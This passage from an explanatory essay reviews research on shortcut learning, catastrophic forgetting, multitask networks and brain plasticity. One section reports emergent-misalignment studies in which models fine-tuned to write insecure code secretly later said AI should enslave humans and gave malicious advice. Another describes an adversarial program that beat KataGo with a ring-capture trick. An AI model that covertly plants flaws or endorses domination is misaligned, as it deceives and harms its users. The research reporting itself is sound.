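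Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys small details of shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The same architecture with modern training kept 62%. These results suggest that the network with basic training was weak because it depended on local detail, and that modern training removed much of this weakness.

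Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often could not agree on which texture the original pictures contained. They made cleaner pictures, each showing either a shape or a texture, and compared how highly a network ranked the correct label for each kind. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 with the old pictures and 0.49 with the new ones. This rules out the popular summary that such networks use only texture. It does not quite refute the 2018 result, because a network may be able to use shape and texture separately and still follow texture when they conflict.

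*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, on the original pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Most of the models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, chose the shape in 53% to 74% of cases. Rewording the question moved one model's rate between 49% and 72%. Language also seems to matter during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained with guidance from language shifted markedly from texture towards shape.

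The best evidence on current models concerns other conflicts. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on seven of them. In one, a word covers a picture of a different object. People named the object 67.5% of the time, while models in a single family, Qwen3.5, ranged from 29.4% to 96.5% depending on size. When told to go by the text, the four models studied most closely did so at least 98% of the time. Instructions worked much less well for choosing between foreground and background, or between fine detail and coarse form. In the models on which the researchers also tried another method, instructions succeeded at most 68% of the time for these choices. Training a few extra inputs for the image network, while leaving all its weights unchanged, raised that figure to between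 87% and 99%. The existing weights could therefore support either choice, and the models could detect more than their usual preference suggested.

### Hospital marks and a weakness at Go

The metal mark in the worked example has a real counterpart. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network, trained by Zech and colleagues (2018), that detected pneumonia well in scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. To see how many cases a network could find by identifying the hospital alone, suppose that two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, with 300 cases of pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. A network that flags every scan from the first hospital finds 300 of the 310 cases, but it also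 flags 700 healthy patients and cannot tell sick from healthy within either hospital.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays failed on scans from new hospitals. Developers had often taken the positive and negative scans from different collections, so almost anything that distinguished the collections, such as text printed on the image, also predicted the disease.

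Careless data collection does not explain such failures in Go. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, learned mainly by playing against itself, so it could generate as many training games as its developers could pay for. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it, and KataGo did not respond to the threat in time. Strong human players learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help.

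KataGo's judgement of positions thus fits the definition of a shortcut, because it worked in training and in ordinary games against strong opponents but failed in a kind of position that good players rarely create. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. Some of these stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring.

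### Puzzles solved by an unintended rule

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have had far more varied training than an image classifier or a Go program. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models solve abstract puzzles using the rule the designer intended. Each puzzle in their test, ConceptARC, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule in words, and judged whether it was the intended rule, a different rule that fitted the examples, or wrong.

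OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, received the grids as tables of numbers and solved about 76% of the 480 puzzles, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers were arbitrary, so the rule would have changed if someone had numbered the colours differently.

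The comparison with people is not quite fair. People saw coloured pictures without numbers, and might have found similar rules if they had been given a table of digits. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. When the models received pictures instead, their scores fell sharply, but they were often better at stating the rule than at producing the answer. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Accuracy alone can therefore underestimate how well a model has understood the rules, as well as overestimate it when the model uses a shortcut.

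Developers have since released much stronger models. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer open-weight models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. A rule that works by luck on one grid is unlikely to work on all ten. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual grids right, but no model solved all ten grids for more than 24% of the puzzles. Although 24% is a poor result for consistency, it is well above what guesswork would produce. A model with an independent 63% chance on each grid would solve all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles.

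Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar patterns of activity inside the models, even when the scenes and exact rules were quite different. So the models had learned something general about operations but did not apply it reliably. Neither study included the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may do better.

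### Orbits without the law of gravitation

A network can also predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated planets orbiting their suns. It predicted positions in solar systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Kepler could predict orbits too, from the geometry of ellipses. Newton explained them with a law that also applies to other problems:

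F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

The force F depends on the two masses and the square of the distance r between them, and G is a constant.

To find out which kind of knowledge the transformer had, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces. Its predictions were poor, although a model that already worked with masses and distances should have needed only a few examples. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the transformer's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

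They found something similar with networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from records of play. When such a network was trained further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the board it produced still had exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had kept the information it needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with orbits to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. Vafa's transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network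 could use. With the last 100, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

These changes affected the interface, the learning method and the amount of history the network could use, but it was still a transformer. This counts against the idea that a transformer cannot represent a physical law. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need no more. The network with 100 positions made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured the ellipse. They also tested a weaker claim than Vafa and colleagues had, because finding the force among a network's internal numbers does not show that the network would use it when learning a new task.

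### Whether people take shortcuts too

Animals and people can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for apparently doing arithmetic, was responding to unconscious signals from its trainer. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle colour differences but were smelling the paint. They also compare shortcuts to how a student might memorise a chapter and do well in a multiple-choice exam, but be unable to answer an essay question. On this view, shortcuts are common in learning and do not set networks apart from brains.

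To test whether people and networks take the same shortcuts, researchers have to teach both from the same ambiguous examples. In *Feature Blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and convolutional networks to sort unfamiliar objects that differed in shape and in one other feature. People relied on shape and often overlooked the other feature, even when it was the better guide. The networks preferred the other feature, and relied on it more as it became more predictive. This held even when the researchers had first trained the networks to favour shape and then frozen most of their layers.

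These results complicate the arguments on both sides of the debate about generality. People resisted the kind of accidental cue that misleads a network, which helps in a world where shape usually identifies an object. But when the researchers removed shape and other overall features, people failed to learn the task at all. They resisted shortcuts because they strongly preferred one kind of solution, so the networks were more flexible in this respect. Since the participants were adults, the experiment cannot show how much of this preference is inborn.

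### Narrow learners or poor data

Poor training data only partly explain why networks take shortcuts, though better data often help. Training on repainted photographs made a network that had followed texture follow shape instead, and a modern training recipe made another much less dependent on local detail. Yet Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data rarely removes the opportunities for shortcuts, because large collections contain accidental regularities too. The training procedure also contributes. In the worked example, the data contained everything needed to learn the right feature, but the network stopped learning it because relying on the mark had already removed most of the error. Architecture can matter too. A convolutional network could not easily have sorted the stars and moons by the corner they appeared in, because it applies the same filters everywhere.

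Shortcuts limit the conditions in which a skill works, but not the number of skills a network can have. A model can perform thousands of tasks and use a shortcut in many of them, as o3 did in some of its puzzles, while a program that only plays Go could in principle use none. The original argument's second claim, that networks rely on shortcuts, is therefore still partly true of recent models, but it does not support the first claim, that each network does one thing. It gives even less support to the claim that a new task needs a new architecture, since the most successful repairs changed the data, the training or the interface.

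Those repairs depended on someone knowing what had gone wrong. Researchers could repaint photographs because they suspected that networks were relying on texture, and they could judge the orbit model because they already knew Newton's law. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports a proposal by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who worked on the ConceptARC study, to borrow the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, which also cannot explain their reasoning. These methods can reveal an unsuspected shortcut only if the experimenter happens to vary the condition it depends on. Where nobody yet knows the right rule, as in much of science, a shortcut may go unnoticed until that condition changes.

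## Experiments on one network trained for many tasks

Today's language models hold many skills in one set of weights. For decades researchers had good reason to doubt this was possible, because networks that learned one task after another tended to lose the ability to do the earlier ones. Whether a network keeps a skill depends on how its developers arrange the training and on what the tasks have in common.

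### Why learning a second task can erase the first

In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add. It first learned the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, and then the 17 that include a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% after five more, and soon to zero. Researchers call this sudden loss catastrophic forgetting. People also forget, but more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the first list faded slowly.

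French traces it to the shared weights that also let a network generalise. A single unit with two inputs and no constant is enough to show how this happens:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose task A requires an output of 1 when the inputs are (1, 0), and task B requires −1 when they are (1, 1). Both weights start at zero. Training on A changes only the first weight, because the second input is 0, and ends with weights of (1, 0). These weights give an output of 1 for B instead of −1. Both of B's inputs are 1, so training on B lowers both weights equally until they reach (0, −1). The unit has now learned B, but its output for A has dropped from 1 to 0. Training on B included no examples of A, so the growing error on A had no effect on the weights. Weights of (1, −2) would have given the correct output for both tasks.

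Forgetting of this kind can be less complete than it looks. French describes networks that failed every test on an old task but relearned it very quickly, though later work found that some forgetting is more thorough. Animals also seem to forget this way. Rats trained to expect food after 40 seconds, then 8, then 40 again switched back no faster than they had switched the first time, as if they had retained nothing of the first interval. Rats that learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

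### Ways to keep an old skill

The simplest remedy is to mix the tasks during training. If examples of A and B arrive together, later examples of A soon correct any step that worsens performance on A, and the weights in the small example settle at (1, −2). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues note in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that mixed training avoids forgetting, and that other researchers had already used it to train single networks to play several Atari games. The DQN, by contrast, learned each game separately.

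If a network has to learn tasks one after another, developers can store examples from earlier tasks and mix them in with the new ones, a method called replay. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the store has to grow with the number of tasks. Some versions avoid this by having a network generate approximate copies of the old examples.

Their own remedy protects the weights that mattered most for the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimises

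error on B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where the sum runs over all the weights. Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of training on A. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how sharply the error on A would rise if that weight moved. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

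In the small example, F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, because the second input is always 0 in task A. The first weight therefore stays at 1 while the second is free to fall to −2. Springs of equal stiffness would do much worse (λ is 1 in both cases):

| How the unit learns B after A | Final weights | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |
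| A and B mixed | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |
| B, with equal springs on both weights | (0.33, −0.67) | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| B, with a spring only on the weight that A needs | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They made a series of tasks from pictures of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. Holding all its connections equally close to their old values left too little freedom to learn new tasks. Holding each connection more or less tightly, depending on how much it mattered to the old tasks, let the network learn many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

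A harder test used ten Atari games in sequence, with one point for each game played at human level or better. An agent with ordinary training never scored more than one point, whereas one with protected weights learned several games. The agent with protected weights also had help from a component that identified the current game, a separate short-term store of experience for each game, and a few weights in every layer reserved for each game.

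### When tasks help or hinder each other

Mixed training prevents learning one task from erasing what the network learned on another, but the tasks may still pull the shared weights in different directions. This conflict is visible in the tasks' gradients. Negative transfer occurs when training on one task makes a network worse at another.

Suppose two tasks share two weights. Task A's error falls fastest if the weights change by (4, 1), in some small unit, and task B's if they change by (−1, 1). A step for one task reduces the other task's error by roughly the product of the two changes to each weight, summed over the weights. For B's step, this sum is 4 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −3, so A's error rises.

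| | Gain from A's step | Gain from B's step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 17 | −3 | 14 |
| Task B | −3 | 2 | −1 |

Task A improves a little less than it would alone, and task B gets worse because A's step is larger than B's and outweighs it. If B's step were (1, 1) instead, each task's step would add 5 to the other's gain, and the network would learn both tasks faster together than separately.

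A conflict between tasks at one point in training can be temporary. In the earlier example with a single unit, the two tasks conflict at the start of mixed training because A pushes the first weight up and B pushes it down, but the unit eventually performs both perfectly. The conflict is permanent only if no setting of the weights suits both tasks, for instance when the same input must produce 1 in one task and −1 in the other. Adding an input that identifies the task can remove even that obstacle, and this changes the network's interface rather than its layers.

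Experimental results depend on how similar the tasks are. French cites work in which a network was first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Catastrophic forgetting disappeared from its later learning in that domain, because new examples resembled what it already knew. Partly similar tasks, however, can interfere with each other more than unrelated ones. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, a network that learned two tasks made faster progress when the relevant dimensions were identical and the tasks had the same structure. When the dimensions were similar but not identical, the tasks interfered with each other. When the dimensions were unrelated, the structure of one task made no difference to learning the other.

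In 2022, DeepMind trained Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights, on a much wider mixture of tasks. It could hold a conversation, play video games, stack blocks with a robot arm and do hundreds of other tasks. It learned them all at the same time, so it could switch between them without forgetting any. One reviewer called the results mediocre, and a system can have many skills without any of them improving the others. But Gato was a clear counterexample to the claim that a trained network does only one thing. Language models, whose pretraining is also a form of mixed training, have since provided stronger counterexamples.

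### Specialised parts inside a general network

A network that performs many tasks might use all its weights for every task, or it might use different weights for different tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked this in their digit experiments by comparing which weights mattered for each task. When two tasks differed only in how a small patch of pixels was shuffled, they relied on much the same weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole picture was shuffled, the tasks used different weights in the early layers, which received very different inputs. They still shared the later layers, since the possible answers were the same ten digits.

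Tasks can also require different features even when the architecture is the same. *A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment by Dobs and colleagues (2022), who wanted to know why the brain processes faces and objects in separate areas. They trained one network to recognise faces and another, with an identical layout, to recognise objects. Each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. This supports the idea that specialisation can be useful, but the specialisation came from training, and neither task needed its own architecture.

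Yang and colleagues (2019) found that specialisation also emerged in recurrent networks that performed 20 cognitive tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. Recurrent networks feed their own activity back in at each moment, so they can retain information about earlier inputs. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll and colleagues (2024) looked for smaller components that several tasks could share. In their example, a person who has learned to look towards a cue can quickly learn to look the opposite way by combining the old skill with a general notion of "opposite".

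*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes a set of 15 such tasks. One group of inputs indicates the current task, four noisy channels carry the sensory information, and another input signals when the network should hold still. Between changes in the input, the network's activity tends to move towards or around certain stable patterns. By locating these patterns and comparing them across tasks, researchers found that networks reuse the same patterns in several tasks. They call these shared pieces of computation dynamical motifs.

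Reuse has limits, however. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, researchers trained 20 networks on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks, including choices between risky options and between bundles of goods, produced activity in largely the same subspace, meaning that the units varied together in the same few ways. A choice among three options needed one extra dimension. The fifth task required the network to remember options presented one after another, and its activity occupied an almost entirely separate subspace. This division matched what the tasks required, although the researchers had not built it in. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) found that monkeys' brains also reuse subspaces across related tasks.

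### Mixture-of-experts models

Some architectures provide separate parts from the start. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router. The router scores the experts for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs:

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

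Here x is the layer's input for that token, each E is the output of a chosen expert, and each g is the weight the router gives that expert. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token. It doesn't run the others, so it can hold far more weights than it uses at any one time.

The router learns during training which experts to use, and developers do not assign subjects to them. Developers usually also train the router to spread tokens evenly so that no hardware sits idle, which discourages specialisation. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much specialisation remains. They gave five models texts on subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming, and recorded which experts the routers chose. A subject's isolation score is 1 minus the average similarity between its pattern of expert choices and those of the other subjects. A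 subject whose texts were sent to the same experts in the same proportions as all the others would score 0.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The Qwen models divide their work by subject more than GLM and DeepSeek do, but all five models show considerable sharing of experts across subjects. Separate experts for each subject are therefore not essential for a capable general model, and the researchers say that specialisation alone does not guarantee good performance. The scores also cannot show what knowledge an expert holds, because a router could distinguish legal from mathematical texts by their vocabulary or layout rather than their subject.

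### People and networks on the same sequence of tasks

Researchers have often contrasted neural networks, which tend to forget old tasks when trained on new ones, with people, who keep learning throughout their lives. Holton, Braun and colleagues compared the two directly by giving people and networks the same tasks in the same order (*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, 2025).

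About 300 volunteers learned where six plants grew on a ring-shaped map in summer and in winter. A fixed rule linked the two locations. For example, each plant's winter location might be 120° clockwise from its summer one. After 120 trials, the volunteers learned six new plants. For some people the rule stayed the same, for others it shifted by 30°, and for the rest it shifted by 180°. Finally, they went back to the first six plants, without feedback on the winter locations. Each volunteer had a matching two-layer network that received the same plants in the same order.

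With a shift of 30°, the networks learned the second task quickly by adjusting what they had already learned, but they lost the first rule and applied the new one to the old plants. With a shift of 180°, they learned more slowly at first but kept the old rule, because they stored the new task in a separate subspace. People also tended to learn the second task more easily, but retain the first less well, when the two rules were similar.

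Individuals varied, though. In the 30° group, 47.5% of those who had learned the second task went on to use its rule for the old plants. Holton and colleagues call these people "lumpers", and the ones who returned to the old rule "splitters". Changing the size of a network's random starting weights could produce similar differences. With small starting weights, a network learned one compact solution for both tasks, while with large ones it kept the plants more separate.

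| | Splitters | Lumpers | Networks with large starting weights | Networks with small starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy on starting the second task | 21 points | 6 points | 43 points | 17 points |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter location they were never told | 69% | 81% | 59% | 94% |
| Accuracy on summer locations, which they had to memorise | 67% | 60% | 69% | 65% |

Lumpers were better at applying the rule to something new, but worse at remembering particular plants and recalling which plants had come first. Their poorer memory makes it less likely that they remembered everything but guessed that the newer rule now applied everywhere, though the experiment does not exclude that.

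Flexible learning has a similar drawback for people and networks here, but the experiment was short and the networks were very simple. Other results show a clear difference between people and networks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes volunteers who judged pictures of trees by their leaves in one garden and by their branches in another. Those who practised one garden at a time later did better on a mixed test than those who practised with the gardens mixed. A standard network, by contrast, needs mixed practice to avoid forgetting the first task it learned.

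### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides causing forgetting, training a network on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write code with security flaws and not to mention the flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave users malicious advice.

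The fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reports that the training set contained 6,000 coding tasks. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, and 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When GPT-4.1, a later model, was trained the same way, about 50% of its answers were misaligned.

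Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models on secure code, and on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Neither kind of training had this effect, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it. The researchers suggest that the effect came from the intention the examples implied, since an assistant that secretly plants flaws in someone's program is acting maliciously.

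Later studies looked for the cause inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI models before and after such training and found patterns of activity that correspond to kinds of character. A "toxic persona" pattern controlled the effect most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) strengthened individual patterns of this kind in well-behaved open-weight models, which then gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for text that activated these patterns found stories about villains and domination. On this account, the models had learned to imitate such characters during pretraining, and training on insecure code made one of them more prominent.

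It may even be easier for a network to become generally malicious than to misbehave in only one field. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the general solution fits the training examples with less error and is more robust to disturbance. The researchers could still produce the narrow solution by penalising changes in other behaviour. In the related research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, models trained with such a penalty gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally.

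The limits of this spread are partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal activity. The further away a question was, the less malicious the answers became after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same material led to significantly more misaligned answers when written as advice, which resembles the test questions, than when written as code. Li and colleagues also dispute the persona account, because a model instructed to play an evil character showed no such decline with distance.

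Nor are all models equally susceptible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour:

change = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100%. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score, and the training method may have changed too few of Qwen's weights to have much effect. The original insecure code had surprisingly little effect on these models. On the eight questions from the first study, it produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across all eight models, although the broader tests detected some changes, such as more discrimination.

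In these experiments, a few thousand training examples of one kind could change how a model with many existing skills behaved on subjects the examples never mentioned. The effect depends on the model and the data, and doesn't always occur. It changes the model's behaviour without adding to its abilities. Training on insecure code taught GPT-4o nothing new about politics or medicine, but made it more likely to respond in a way it was already capable of. Separate evidence is needed to show whether practising one skill improves a distant one, such as whether chess training helps with mathematics.

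Broad effects also make repairs hard to judge. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found an equally quick recovery, but then traced much of it to a difference in length between the good and bad responses in the training data. After the lengths were evened out, further training could make the models misbehave again. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compared four ways of preventing the problem during fine-tuning. Mixing in carefully chosen examples from a general instruction dataset worked best overall, similar to how mixed training keeps a network from forgetting.

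## Studies of the brain and of human skill transfer

Since one set of weights can hold many skills, the contrast between networks and people now depends on the claim that the brain can learn almost anything. This could mean that brain tissue has no fixed function and experience determines what it does, that a person can learn nearly any skill, or that learning each skill helps with the others. These ideas need separate tests, because flexible brain tissue would not guarantee that learning chess improves arithmetic.

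### Regions with particular jobs

The fusiform face area is a patch of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, on the underside of the brain. It responds far more to faces than to other objects, and the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher did much of the research on it. According to *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), people who lose this area have permanent difficulty with faces. Some of the preparation for faces is inborn. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight. Each individual then learns particular faces from experience.

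In most people, language relies mainly on areas in the left half of the brain. A large stroke there can take away both speech and comprehension. Some children who have such a stroke around birth go on to speak normally, but *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that adults recover much less.

Written words also have their own region, the visual word form area, and damage near it can leave adults barely able to read, even though they can still speak and write. Yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced an area for reading. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposes that learning to read takes over a piece of visual cortex that was already good at recognising small shapes and had suitable connections to language areas. The old and new jobs would then be closely matched, which would explain why reading uses much the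 same place in everyone. So a region's specialisation need not be inborn, just as artificial networks develop specialised parts that nobody designed.

Some regions work on almost any demanding task. The neuroscientist John Duncan described a "multiple-demand" network in the frontal and parietal lobes, which becomes more active as tasks get harder, whether they involve words, numbers or positions in space. It is the best candidate for a general-purpose system in the brain. But it cannot replace every specialised region, since people who lose the face area struggle to recognise faces even though they still have this network.

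### How much wiring a genome can specify

Zador argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to evolution rather than learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Evolution should often favour inborn skill. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month.

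A genome is too small, however, to list the connections in a large brain. Zador estimates that a human brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits in total, less than a gigabyte. A list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit, even if the genome had nothing else to encode. By contrast, the tiny worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which could be listed in only about 58,000 bits.

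In mammals, therefore, the genome has to supply rules for growing connections. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls this compression of wiring into rules the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it may favour rules with many uses. He points out that visual and auditory cortex, for example, have much the same wiring.

The calculation does not show how much of an adult's wiring comes from experience. A short set of rules might produce elaborate instincts, as in deer mice, or a learner that starts out nearly blank. Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. He still concludes that what people call artificial general intelligence "is not general at all" but a specialised set of human abilities, which only a machine structured much like a brain could match. Writing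 in 2019, he also judged that networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Language models have since made that judgement out of date, and engineers did not copy their transformer architecture from the wiring of the cortex.

### Brain tissue that receives unusual input

If cortex can do whatever its input requires, an area that receives signals from a different sense should perform a new function. Makin and Krakauer set three conditions for saying that this has happened. The area must receive an input it does not normally receive, it must perform a computation it does not normally perform, and the result must matter for behaviour. They conclude that none of the famous cases meets all three.

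In the best-known case, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets. They damaged one of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye, and cut the fibres that carry signals from the ear to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. As *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains, this surgery causes fibres from the eye to grow into the auditory thalamus. The auditory cortex then receives signals from the eye. When the ferrets were adults, cells in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, and cells that responded to similar angles formed patches, as they do in visual cortex.

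In 2000, von Melchner and colleagues tested whether ferrets could use their auditory cortex to see. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. After the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway on the rewired side, the ferrets still recognised lights as lights. When they also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could hardly detect lights on the opposite side of their field of view, which that half of the brain handles, but they still detected sounds.

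The rewired cortex thus did useful visual work, but it only partly matched normal visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer object that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which does not require the map of line angles that made the case famous. The relay station also kept its normal arrangement of cells, according to a 2012 review of brain connections. And the auditory cortex of ordinary ferrets already contains some neurons that respond to visual input. Sur and his colleagues themselves suggested that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever signals reach them. If so, the experiment resembles feeding chess positions to an image network, because in both cases the existing layout already suited the new input. Nobody knows whether the frontal cortex, which has a different structure, would have adapted as well.

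When blind people read Braille with their fingers, their visual cortex becomes active. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, doubled their reading errors compared with pulses into the air. This could mean that the visual cortex has taken over touch, but the errors may have had more to do with language than with feeling the dots. The pulses caused more disruption than pulses over the brain's touch area for the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were merely helping with touch. Later work found that such pulses also disrupt the processing of word meanings. The effect of the pulses can also spread to other brain areas.

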